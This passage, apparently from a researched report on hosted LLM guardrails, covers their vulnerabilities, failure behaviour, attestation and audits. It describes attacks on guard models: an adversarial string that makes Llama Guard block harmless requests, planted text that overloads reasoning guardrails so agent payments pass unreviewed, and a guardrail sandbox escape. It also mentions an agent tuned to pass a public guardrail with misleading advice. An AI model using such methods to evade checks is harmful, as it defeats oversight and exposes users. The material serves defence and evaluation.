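Another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-40217, was in the guardrail feature itself. LiteLLM lets administrators write a guardrail as a short Python program and test it on sample text before using it. The server ran these tests in a sandbox that mainly searched the code for forbidden words, which an attacker could disguise to escape. OSV's *LiteLLM has a sandbox escape in custom-code guardrail* (2026) notes that in LiteLLM's standard container image, the escaped code would run with full administrator rights on the server.

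An attacker first needed an administrator's key to the gateway, but some customers never change the example key in LiteLLM's documentation. The security firm X41 D-Sec (2026) published an advisory on 9 April that listed no fixed version. The fix came out on 15 April, and the first probes reached decoy servers run by the security company Zenity the same day. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests by 24 May, using 47 different keys. On the first day, 520 of the requests arrived, and they only checked whether a guessed key worked and whether the server would run code. In May, other addresses sent programs meant to steal keys or run commands. Zenity tried two of those programs on a vulnerable copy of LiteLLM, and both worked.

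In June, CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting another LiteLLM flaw, as Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports. These cases don't show that LiteLLM is less secure than commercial guardrails. Anyone can look for mistakes in its source code, and its maintainers have to disclose the flaws they fix so that customers know to upgrade, whereas a vendor that runs its own private software can fix a flaw without telling anyone.

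### Why one weakness can affect every customer

A vendor that hosts its software can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but until it does, the flaw exposes all of them. The same is true of mistakes in the guard model. Training and updating a separate model for each customer would be expensive, so a vendor usually runs one model and one core set of rules for all of its customers. An attacker who finds a phrase that the model misjudges can then use it against any of them.

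The attacker can also search for such a phrase without alerting the target, by opening an account with the vendor and trying thousands of variations. If the guard model is open, the attacker can download it and search on their own computer, so even the vendor won't notice. Cloudflare's gateway, for example, uses Llama Guard 3 8B, which anyone can download.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) describes an attack that makes Llama Guard 3 block harmless requests. The attack program started with a harmful prompt and repeatedly replaced or deleted pieces of it, keeping versions that were short, looked innocent and made the model flag as many harmless requests as possible. The resulting string of about 30 characters made the model block more than 97% of the requests containing it, whether they were general questions, programming tasks or maths problems.

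The attacker still has to get the string into other people's requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could change the template that a user's software adds to every prompt, by breaking into the software or tricking the user into installing a bad template. A document that a chatbot quotes in its prompts might also carry the string, though they didn't test this. They tested the public model, not Cloudflare's gateway. If the string works there too, customers who set the gateway to block would lose service, and those who set it to flag would get many false alerts.

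Images can carry the same kind of attack. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attacker, perhaps a competitor of an image-editing service, who posts ordinary photos of pets or landscapes online after making changes too small to see. When people download these photos and upload them to the service, its guard model flags them as violent or sexual, so the service rejects the requests and may penalise the users.

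Guard models also raise false alarms when nobody is attacking them. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports a guard that blocked 76% to 81% of a set of harmless prompts chosen to be hard to judge. It also cautions against taking comfort from the image researchers' false-alarm rate of at most 0.4% on unaltered photos. The researchers had already removed the photos that the guard flagged, so their figure doesn't measure how often the guard is wrong in normal use.

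### When the guardrail doesn't answer

A guardrail may return no verdict because it has crashed, lost its connection or taken too long. The system then either lets traffic through unchecked (failing open) or stops it (failing closed). During an outage, a hospital chatbot might leak a record if it fails open, and it leaves patients without answers if it fails closed.

Traefik's gateway software fails closed. It can run several guard models at the same time, and an error in any of them makes the whole request fail, according to Traefik's *From Regex to GPU* (2026). ShieldAgent, a research guardrail for agents that operate a desktop computer, can also fail closed. If its answer breaks off before the verdict, the program that reads the answer can treat the action as unsafe.

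With a side call, the customer's own code determines what happens when the guardrail doesn't answer, and the developer may never have thought about that case. Suppose the application blocks a message only when Check Point's "flagged" field is true. If the service doesn't answer, there is no field to read, and the application might let the message through or crash. The only way to be sure what it will do is to disconnect the guardrail in a test.

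A hosted inline gateway gives the customer less choice. If only its guard model is down, the gateway can still pass messages on, but if the whole gateway is down, nothing gets through, whatever the settings. The customer could prepare a backup route directly to the model provider, but traffic on that route would have no guardrail.

Blocking can also do more harm to an agent than to a chatbot. Traefik warns that many agents treat a refusal as a system failure, so one blocked step can crash a long task. Its gateway lets customers send a normal-looking reply explaining that a policy blocked the request, so the agent can try something else.

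### How overload turns either choice against the customer

An attacker can also cause an outage. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, studied guardrails that use a language model to reason about each action an agent proposes before deciding whether to allow it. They planted text in web pages, files and messages that imitated the guardrail's own method of analysis. The guardrail treated the text as part of its task and kept analysing.

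The researchers developed the text on one open model and then tried it on others, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The guardrails produced 13 to 63 times as much reasoning as usual, and in a test with several agents working together, one check took more than 12 minutes. Because the text worked on several models, switching to a different vendor's guardrail might not help. A common filter for prompt injection rated the planted text as almost certainly harmless.

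Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of a time limit by building an online shop with hidden text in its pages and giving an agent ten shopping tasks. Without the attack, the agent completed five. Under attack, with the guardrail set to block any action it hadn't finished checking within 30 seconds, the agent completed three tasks and had 34 of its 55 actions blocked. When a timeout allowed the action instead, the agent completed six. In one of those tasks, 10 of the guardrail's checks timed out over 11 steps, and the agent entered payment details and bought the goods without any review. With only ten tasks, the difference between five and six could easily be chance, but the unreviewed payment shows that if a guardrail allows actions when it times out, an attacker can bypass review by causing timeouts.

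Limiting how much the guardrail can write has the same drawback. In the test with several agents, a guardrail under sustained attack reached its limit before it gave a verdict, and it passed malicious text that it would normally have blocked.

An overloaded guardrail can delay people who never touched the planted text. In one test, four agents shared a guardrail, and when one agent read a poisoned document, the others had to wait about two minutes and the whole system got 23% less work done. All four agents belonged to one system, so the test doesn't show that one customer of a vendor could slow down another. A large vendor has many machines and can limit each customer's usage. But an attacker who poisoned a popular web page could slow checks for many customers at once, because all their agents might read it.

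Guard models that return only a short label are much harder to overload. ShieldAgent normally stops after a brief analysis. Zhou and colleagues made it run long by also forcing it to continue past its usual stopping point, which an attacker who can only plant text normally couldn't do. A customer worried about overload might prefer a simple classifier for most checks, though it would probably miss some attacks that a reasoning model would catch.

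Customers can also choose a different failure setting for each kind of action. While the guardrail is down, an agent at the hospital could keep answering questions about visiting hours but not send records or change prescriptions. An attacker who overloads the guardrail would then get little more than unchecked answers about visiting hours. However, someone has to decide in advance which actions are harmless, and an agent with broad permissions may have few harmless actions.

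### How a guardrail adds to downtime

Suppose the model provider and the guardrail are each up 99.9% of the time and their outages are independent. Each is then down for 8.76 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

If the guardrail fails closed, the chatbot needs both services, and both are up 0.999 × 0.999 = 99.8% of the time. The chatbot's yearly downtime doubles from 8.8 hours to 17.5.

If the guardrail fails open, the chatbot is down for only 8.8 hours a year, the same as before the hospital bought the guardrail. For another 8.75 hours, the model works but the guardrail doesn't. At 10,000 messages a day, about 3,600 messages go unchecked in that time.

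Attackers can time their attacks to an outage, either by causing one, as Zhou and colleagues did, or by waiting for the vendor's public status page to announce one. If attacks arrived at random, the outages would hardly matter, because a guardrail that normally stops 90% of attacks would still stop 89.9% of them over the year.

Adding guards increases downtime if the chatbot needs a response from all of them. Traefik's published example runs three guards on two separate services, so with the model provider the chatbot depends on three services. If each has 99.9% uptime, the chatbot would be down for about 26 hours a year. Running the guards in parallel makes each request faster but doesn't make a failure less likely.

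If the guardrail and the model provider rely on the same cloud company, they may go down together, which would bring total downtime closer to 8.8 hours than to 17.5. Failing open wouldn't help during such an outage, because the model would be down too.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

At about 11:30 UTC on 18 November 2025, many services that rely on Cloudflare's network began returning errors, according to the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes (2025). The outage affected OpenAI, Anthropic, X and many others. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) puts the significant failures at about two hours and ten minutes, a quarter of the downtime that a service with 99.9% uptime can have in a year. Full recovery came at 17:06 UTC, according to stas-in-ops (2025), a blog that summarised Cloudflare's own report.

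The failure began in a Cloudflare security check that scores each request to estimate whether it came from a bot. The check relies on a regularly updated file listing the features to examine. A change to database permissions, not an attack, put duplicate entries in this file, which doubled in size and exceeded a built-in limit. Cloudflare's newer traffic software crashed when it tried to use the file, and requests failed. Its older software kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Low scores indicate bots, so a website that blocked bots would have turned away human visitors.

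This outage came from Cloudflare's bot check, not its AI guardrail, but the two do similar jobs in similar places. The bot check reads each request, uses a model to judge it, and depends on data that Cloudflare sends to its whole network. One bad file caused a complete failure for some customers and many false alarms for others, depending on which software their traffic passed through. A guardrail vendor could make the same mistake when it sends out a new list of forbidden phrases or a new version of its guard model.

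On 5 December, a different change caused failures for 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. sysdesign-wiki's *Code Orange* (2026) explains that both changes reached the whole network within seconds, without first being tested on a small part of it. Guardrail vendors also have a reason to hurry, because a new attack may be spreading while they test the rule that would stop it.

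People improvise when a service they depend on stops working. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies to ask themselves, such as whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved online services, and whether anyone had a plan to undo the temporary fixes. A guardrail that fails closed could lead to similar workarounds. If a hospital's chatbot stops answering, a doctor may paste a patient's notes into a public one, where the hospital has no guardrail.

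By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished the changes it says would have prevented both outages. It now releases changes to settings more like new software, gradually and with checks along the way. It also prefers systems to "fail stale", meaning they keep using the last working version when a new one is faulty. A guardrail vendor could do the same with its rules, so that customers would miss the newest rule for a while but keep all the others.

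If the customer can't reach the guardrail at all, failing stale doesn't help, but a simpler check on the customer's own machines can. Traefik's gateway includes one that looks for patterns such as credit card numbers, usually in under a millisecond and without contacting any other service. It would miss a cleverly worded attack, but it could still keep card numbers out of the chatbot's answers during an outage.

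## Checking a guardrail with secure hardware and signatures

A customer can test a hosted guardrail by sending it known attacks and planting canary credentials in its traffic, but neither test shows which code the vendor is running or who can read the server's memory. Secure hardware can provide some of this information. An enclave prevents the machine's operator from reading the text, and remote attestation gives the customer a hardware-signed statement of exactly which code the enclave is running. Digital signatures from the model provider let the customer detect rewritten responses.

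### How remote attestation works

In an enclave, the processor stops all other software, including the operating system, from reading part of the memory. Many designs also encrypt that part, as Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor*. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, or simulated computer, this way. A cloud company runs many virtual machines on one server under a control program called a hypervisor. Amazon's version, Nitro Enclaves, relies on Amazon's own hypervisor.

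Isolation doesn't help a customer who can't tell what is running inside. The router that Xie and colleagues built, which they call AEGIS, lets a customer find out in these steps:

1. The operator publishes the source code and exact instructions for building it. The customer reads the source, builds it and records the hash of the result.
2. When the operator starts the enclave, the hardware hashes the code it loads.
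3. A small program on the customer's side connects and sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The hardware signs a document that contains the hash of the loaded code, the nonce and a hash of the enclave's TLS certificate.
5. The customer's program checks the signature, compares the code's hash with the recorded one, and confirms that the nonce and certificate belong to this connection. It also checks that debugging is off, because a debugging mode could let the operator look inside.
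6. If everything matches, the program sends the text over that connection. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The nonce stops the operator from reusing an old document. The certificate ties the document to the connection, so the operator can't show proof from a genuine enclave while receiving the text somewhere else. The customer also needs to check the document before sending the request. Xie and colleagues note that earlier gateways with attestation allowed this check only after the request was sent, when it was too late to protect the request if the check failed.

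If a vendor published only a hash, the customer could confirm that the vendor was running the same program as last week, but that program might be copying every prompt to a database. The customer needs the source code to learn what the program does. They also need a reproducible build, which produces an identical file from the same source every time, to check that the source matches the hash. Many builds aren't reproducible, often because they record details such as the time.

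Somebody still has to read the source code. To test whether coding agents could do this, Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in a small copy of the trusted code. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. The test was small and used flaws the researchers designed themselves, and someone hiding a back door would try harder to disguise it.

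A dishonest operator might also prepare a special version for one customer. AEGIS makes this visible by requiring the operator to record each release in a public log that nobody can change without being detected. The customer's program rejects any version missing from the log.

### What AEGIS protects and what it leaks

AEGIS divides a router into two parts. The 851 lines of trusted code in the enclave terminate the customer's TLS connection, pass requests and responses along unchanged, and hold the list of permitted destinations. An ordinary server outside the enclave checks customers' access keys, chooses which provider account to use, stores the provider keys and handles billing. The two parts exchange 18 fields, none of which can carry message text or a network address. The server can therefore choose a provider from the enclave's list, but it can't send the text anywhere else.

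Xie and colleagues tried the two main attacks that Liu and colleagues had described and both variants of injection. All four succeeded against an ordinary router. They failed against AEGIS because they depend on readable text, and the operator's server had only encrypted text. When Xie and colleagues recorded the traffic passing through that server, they found no readable prompts or responses.

The protection adds little delay compared with a model call, which takes about a second, so few users would notice it. With a local stand-in for the model provider, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay code on an ordinary server added 3.7, so the enclave and its checks accounted for 2.0. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a 1-megabyte request and 183 for a 4-megabyte one, about the size of a request with images. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds.

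AEGIS doesn't hide the account, the provider, the number of tokens, or the length and timing of messages. Many services send an answer a few tokens at a time, and someone who sees the size and timing of each encrypted piece can work out the tokens' lengths and reconstruct some of the text. Xie and colleagues point out that the router's operator is better placed to do this than an outside eavesdropper, because all the traffic crosses the operator's server and the operator can generate training examples with its own accounts. Padding every piece to the same size inside the enclave would hide the lengths, but Xie and colleagues haven't built this.

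The model provider still reads everything. AEGIS authenticates the provider by its ordinary web certificate, so an attacker who obtained a fraudulent certificate could impersonate the provider.

### Why a guardrail needs more trusted code

AEGIS can stay small because it never changes the text. A guardrail has to interpret the text and may have to remove a name or replace an answer. If its filter ran outside the enclave, the enclave would have to send it readable text, exposing what the enclave is meant to protect. The filter therefore has to run inside, where it becomes part of the code the customer trusts.

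The closest comparison Xie and colleagues give is OpenGradient's open-source gateway, which converts requests and handles payments inside its enclave. Counted the same way, the gateway has 10,434 lines of code and AEGIS has 1,236. (The figure of 851 comes from a narrower count.) A guardrail that also routed traffic would need a filter in addition to the gateway's code.

Attestation also proves less when a guardrail can edit messages. AEGIS's code only passes text along, so proving that it ran is enough to prove that the text arrived unchanged. If a guardrail's code can rewrite messages, the customer knows only that the code handled them.

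A guard model is harder to inspect than ordinary code. Attestation can prove that the enclave loaded a particular copy of Llama Guard 3 8B, but nobody can read its roughly 8 billion parameters and work out which attacks it will miss, so the customer has to test it.

Vendors also update filters often, and each change to an enclave's code produces a new hash, which the customer has to check. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* describes a gateway that avoids most of these checks by keeping its code fixed and loading routes and prices as signed data. A guardrail could load its rules the same way, but the code's hash wouldn't show which rules were in force. Unless the customer checked the rules separately, anyone with the vendor's signing key could replace them with rules that let everything through.

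A guardrail that runs outside the traffic path and returns only a verdict would be easier to attest than an inline gateway, because its code doesn't have to route traffic or edit text.

### How Proof-of-Guardrail works

People who use an agent that someone else runs have to take the developer's word that it has a guardrail. The developer may not want to publish the agent, because its instructions are part of the product. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets the developer prove which guardrail ran while keeping the agent private.

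The developer wraps the open-source guardrail in a program that controls everything entering and leaving the agent, and places both in a Nitro enclave. The hardware hashes the wrapper and guardrail together. The developer then loads the private agent, which the hash doesn't cover.

Suppose a user sends a message *x* and the agent produces a response *r* that the guardrail allows. The wrapper computes

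*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

and the hardware signs a document containing *d* and the hash of the code. The user already has *x* and *r*, so they can compute *d* themselves and compare. If the developer swaps in a response that never went through the guardrail, the two values differ. If the developer changes the guardrail, the code's hash differs.

Jin and colleagues tested this by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. The check detected every change, which confirms that they implemented the cryptography correctly, but they didn't test attacks on the enclave itself.

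They also measured the delay with two guardrails, one using Llama Guard 3 to detect harmful content and the other using the fact-checking program Loki.

| Task | Ordinary server | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's response in the Llama Guard test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Agent's response in the Loki test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

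Producing each signed document took a further 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The times varied a lot between requests, so the percentages are rough. A person chatting with the agent could probably tolerate the delay, but it would add up for an agent that needs a check at each of 50 steps.

The enclave server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for the ordinary one. Over a 30-day month, the bill rises from about $7 to $138, which a hospital could easily afford. The ordinary server was very small, so a vendor that already rents large machines would see a smaller relative increase.

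In this test, the guard model ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent the text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter and acted on the answer. The proof therefore shows that the wrapper requested a verdict and applied it, but the user has to trust OpenRouter and the company hosting the model to have run Llama Guard honestly. Those companies could also read the text. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust outside services, and they don't try to hide the conversation from the developer. A hospital that wanted to hide prompts from its guardrail vendor would need to have the guard model run inside an enclave too.

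### Why proof that a guardrail ran isn't proof of safety

In the same study, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe messages in the ToxicChat dataset (a recall of 0.54). The other 46% would get past the guard model, each with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked it. About four in ten of the messages it flagged were harmless (a precision of 0.59). These figures would be different on other text.

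A dishonest developer can also work around the guardrail without changing it. Because the guardrail is public, the developer can run it privately and adjust the agent until its misleading answers pass. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that offers false advice along with a valid proof.

The wrapper might also have a flaw. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only instructions written for the model. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, explains that attestation proves what code the machine loaded, not whether the code is correct. In guardrails-ai, a flaw let rule files run commands. If a guardrail in an enclave had the same flaw, an attacker could exploit it while the attestation remained valid.

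Commercial vendors have good reason not to publish their filters, since competitors could copy them and attackers could practise on them. A vendor could keep the guard model secret and publish only the code around it, along with the model's hash. The customer could then confirm that the vendor was using the same model they had tested, but couldn't tell how it would treat a message they hadn't tried. Alternatively, an outside auditor could inspect the filter in private and vouch for its hash, but the customer would then have to trust the auditor.

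### What signed responses would add

If model providers signed their responses, a customer could detect rewriting without trusting the guardrail vendor or its hardware. Luo and colleagues designed such a scheme, called sign-c. A program at the provider signs the model's tool calls, and a program beside the agent checks the signature before the agent acts.

Routers often reformat messages harmlessly, for example by reordering fields, and a signature over the exact bytes would fail each time. The scheme instead signs the parts of a response that determine what the agent does, which are the tools' names and arguments, their order, and the reason the model stopped. The signature also covers numbers identifying the session and turn, so nobody can reuse an old tool call. The customer's program is set up in advance to require signatures from this provider, so if an intermediary removes one, the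 program treats the response as tampered with. In tests on a widely used open-source router, sign-c rejected every altered response and no genuine ones, and it added 0.0167% to the response time.

The signature does not cover the ordinary text of an answer. That is acceptable for an agent that acts only through tool calls, but not for the hospital's chatbot, because a gateway could still change a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg in an answer and the signature would remain valid. The provider would have to sign the whole answer to prevent that.

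Signatures don't stop an intermediary from reading messages. Luo and colleagues offer a separate layer that encrypts messages between the customer and the provider, leaving only the routing information readable. This works for a router but not for a guardrail, which has to read messages to check them.

If the provider signs a whole response, a guardrail that removes a patient's name from it breaks the signature, just as an attacker's edit would. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes that the guardrail sign a receipt for each edit. The provider signs the original response, and the receipt links the hash of the original to the hash of the edited version. The customer can then check that an approved guardrail made the change and that nobody else altered the response afterwards. The receipt doesn't show whether the edit was sensible. If the guardrail edits a streamed response, the customer can verify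 it only once it is complete, so an agent shouldn't act on it before then.

Luo and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that model providers don't attach signatures of this kind. A provider could do so with little work, by adding one line to each response for the signature and publishing its key on its website. Customers can't make this change themselves, but AEGIS works without the provider's cooperation.

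#### Signed records from the gateway

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* combines an enclave with signatures and also needs no help from the provider. The customer states which providers the gateway may use, in what order, and at what prices, such as provider A first and B only if A times out. The enclave enforces these terms. When the response ends, it signs a record of every attempt, the number of tokens the provider reported, the expected charge, and a hash of the full response.

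The customer's program compares this record with its own copy of the request and response. In one test, the researchers deleted a failed first attempt from the record, and the program rejected the altered record. A record like this would have helped the customers whose relays reported thousands of unexplained input tokens, since it would show the provider's own count.

The system added 0.442 milliseconds when handling one request at a time, and it peaked at 10,650 requests a second, compared with 13,500 for an unprotected gateway. These figures were measured on an ordinary computer without an enclave. The researchers also completed 30 live requests through a Nitro enclave, which showed that the design works but didn't test its performance under heavy use. The record arrives only at the end, so they advise waiting for it before taking any action that can't be undone.

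The same kind of record could include a guardrail's verdict, the version of its rules and a hash of the text it checked. The customer would then have evidence about each decision that the vendor couldn't rewrite later. But the hashes would need protecting, because someone could use them to confirm a guess at the text.

### Attacks on the hardware

All of these guarantees depend on the company that makes or runs the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that customers using the technology don't have to trust the cloud company's hypervisor, but they must still trust the company not to tamper physically with the running machine. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that a chip maker working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake enclave. They might not be able to read an enclave that was already running, but they could trick customers into sending text to the fake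 one.

Researchers have also broken enclaves without the manufacturer's help.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail and Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to fit a device between the memory and its slot | Extract secrets, including Intel's attestation keys |
| BadFuse (May 2026) | Control of the software and firmware on a server with a first-generation SEV-SNP chip | Forge AMD attestations for any firmware version |
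| DDRop (September 2026) | One brief physical visit, then control of the server's software | Forge Intel TDX attestations |
| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card | Read and change protected memory, and forge AMD attestations |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Read secrets from AMD's protected virtual machines |

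The two attacks from 2025 exploit a shortcut in how server processors encrypt memory. Sakurai explains that the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an attacker who monitors the memory with a device can learn from repeated patterns. A fix would require new hardware, which Sakurai considers unrealistic for now. AMD responded to the research in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), stating that it plans no fix because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks.

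*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) made such attacks much more practical. The device it describes costs $159 in parts, and an attacker can install it in minutes. It makes the memory ignore chosen updates, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. The researchers used it to give a virtual machine running code of their choice the same hash as a legitimate one, and Intel's technology then issued a valid attestation for it. They list data-centre staff, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as ways to get a device installed. An enclave may therefore not protect a hospital's prompts from a government that can order the cloud company to give it physical access to the servers.

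Other attacks need no physical access. Attestations include the firmware version so that customers can reject machines with known flaws, and AMD designed its signing keys so that old firmware couldn't be passed off as new firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, ran their own code on outdated firmware and extracted the secret from which the chip derives all those keys. A server with old, vulnerable firmware could then pass as updated.

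XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's security processor during startup. The attacker redirects the processor's reads and writes to a device they control, so the processor's checks pass while the real protections remain unset. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers read and wrote protected memory in all 1,000 attempts, but they tested only one chip. In the other November attack, *SKYFALL*, the hypervisor recovers data left in the processor's cache. AMD dated its first fixes 12 August and planned to give server makers further firmware in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Customers who rent servers have to rely on the cloud company to install the fixes.

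Even when the hardware is sound, an attacker can divert the connection to it. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on diversion attacks, in which a customer verifies a genuine enclave but sends the data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. AEGIS also ties its attestation to a TLS connection, so prospective users have reason to check whether the attack applies to it.

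Sakurai proposes a partial remedy. Each of the main processor designs gives the chip a unique identifier, and a cloud company could sign certificates for the chips in its own data centres. A customer could then reject an attestation from a machine in an attacker's home. The check takes about 5 milliseconds, but it doesn't help if the attacker works in the data centre.

How much these attacks matter depends on whom the customer wants to keep out. If the guardrail vendor rents its machines from a large cloud company, the vendor's employees and intruders in its systems normally can't control the hypervisor or start-up firmware. An enclave can still keep them from reading the text, as long as the code inside has no exploitable flaw. It protects less well against the cloud company itself or a vendor that owns its servers. AEGIS and Proof-of-Guardrail both run on Nitro Enclaves, while the attacks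 in the table target Intel's and AMD's designs. Amazon signs the attestations for Nitro, so customers of such a service have to trust Amazon.

### Attested services in 2026

Xie and colleagues name three existing gateways with attestation, from OpenGradient, RedPill and Phala, but don't describe any of them as guardrails. A customer who wants an attested guardrail should ask the vendor whether the filter and the guard model both run inside the enclave, since a vendor could attest a small front end and send the text to an ordinary server for the check. The customer also needs to know whether they can rebuild the code and get the same hash, and whether their own software will check the attestation before it sends anything.

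A customer can't answer these questions from a service's "confidential" label, as the intrusion at NEAR AI showed. If the attestation at Phala covered the security measures missing from the compromised server, a customer's program could have checked the attestation first and refused to send the text.

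## Audits, contracts and legal duties

Attested guardrails are rare, so most buyers judge a vendor by its documents. The vendor sends a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, the buyer's security team asks questions, and the lawyers agree on a contract. These steps can show the buyer how carefully the vendor works and who pays if something goes wrong, but they don't stop an intruder.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 examine

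SOC 2 is an audit report designed by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Only an independent accounting firm can issue one. The vendor describes its system and lists its controls, which are routine security measures such as "a manager approves every request to view customer text". For a Type 2 report, the accountants test whether those controls worked over a past period, usually three to twelve months. They might pick 25 employees who left during that period and check whether each lost access promptly. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a single date.

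The SOC 2 criteria cover five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Only security is compulsory. LLM Gateway announced that its Type 2 audit covered the first three. Of the optional categories, processing integrity comes closest to covering whether a guardrail works, because it concerns whether a system does its job completely and accurately.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that a company has a working process for finding its security risks, choosing measures against them and reviewing the results.

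| | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | An independent accounting firm | A certification body, preferably an accredited one |
| What they examine | Whether the vendor's listed controls worked | Whether the vendor manages its security risks systematically |
| Period | Usually 3 to 12 months in the past | Valid for three years, with a smaller audit each year |
| What the buyer sees | A long report with each test and its result, usually under a confidentiality agreement | A short certificate that states the scope |
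| Does it measure how many attacks the guardrail catches? | Not normally | No |

A vendor could therefore pass both audits with a guard model that misses 46% of unsafe messages, as Llama Guard 3 did in one of Proof-of-Guardrail's tests.

Vendors choose what an audit covers. A vendor might have its cloud service audited but leave out its open-source package, or an experimental tool that holds a powerful key. Many SOC 2 reports exclude the controls at the vendor's suppliers, so the buyer needs a separate report from the vendor's cloud host.

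Even within an audit's scope, auditors check only samples. Suppose a company had to replace 200 exposed keys during the audit period and missed one. An auditor who checked 25 of the 200 would have a one-in-eight chance of finding the key that still worked.

AIUC-1, a newer standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company developed for AI agents, involves technical testing. Schellman, an audit firm that offers the certification and so has an interest in promoting it, says the tests validate a product's guardrails. The AICPA is piloting a related certification with the same company and expects a full launch in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. A buyer would have to check whether such a certificate covers the guardrail itself or only an agent that uses it. KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for an internal interviewing agent, and one of its staff told CFO Dive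 that the certificate is evidence of rigour but doesn't make the agent immune from risk.

### LiteLLM, Delve and the disputed audits

Preparing for an audit is tedious, so companies buy software that collects the evidence. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells such software and claims more than 1,700 customers. One of them was LiteLLM, whose enterprise page described the company as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified, according to TechInformed. TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'* reported that LiteLLM had used Delve to get its certifications.

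#### The accusation and the denial

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused the company Delve of faking compliance for hundreds of customers (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer claims to work for one of those customers and to have compared notes with people at several others.

The central allegation is that Delve supplied fabricated evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. Two audit firms allegedly handled more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months and signed what they received. DeepDelver also describes a public "trust page" that listed security measures before the customer had done any work. It advertised a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, when the customer had only run a vulnerability scan.

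Some of the evidence comes from a leaked spreadsheet of audit reports. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical standard text, with the same grammatical errors. The auditor's conclusions were identical in all 259 Type 2 reports, including a sentence with a missing word.

Delve denied the accusations on 20 March. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company issues no audit reports, and that licensed auditors test the controls independently and write the final opinions. Delve says the ready-made minutes and policies are templates for customers to correct, and reports look alike because many companies adopt the same standard controls. Customers may also use their own auditor.

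In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers and admitted that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve offered free repeat audits and penetration tests, removed some audit firms from its network, and halted any automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik also blamed the posts on an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences and stolen internal data.

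#### What the two accounts have in common

Kaushik describes the leaked spreadsheet as Delve's own, so both sides accept that it is real. They disagree about what it proves and how it got out. DeepDelver says it was publicly accessible, while Delve says somebody stole it. Delve also says that customers receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls, which is a strange order even if the auditors later did all their work properly.

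Matching text in different clients' audit reports can be a serious fault even if the auditor fabricated nothing. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a firm breaks professional standards if it gives different clients identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures. The AICPA told the accountants who inspect audit firms to look for this, often by comparing about five of a firm's SOC 2 audits. Matching text alone doesn't prove that nobody ran the tests, because accountants also reuse standard phrases.

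The AICPA has also said it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it doesn't name. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, removed the company from its programme, and that a Delve founder described this as "parting ways". The inquiry and the removal suggest that people took the accusation seriously, but they don't establish that it is true.

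#### LiteLLM's new report

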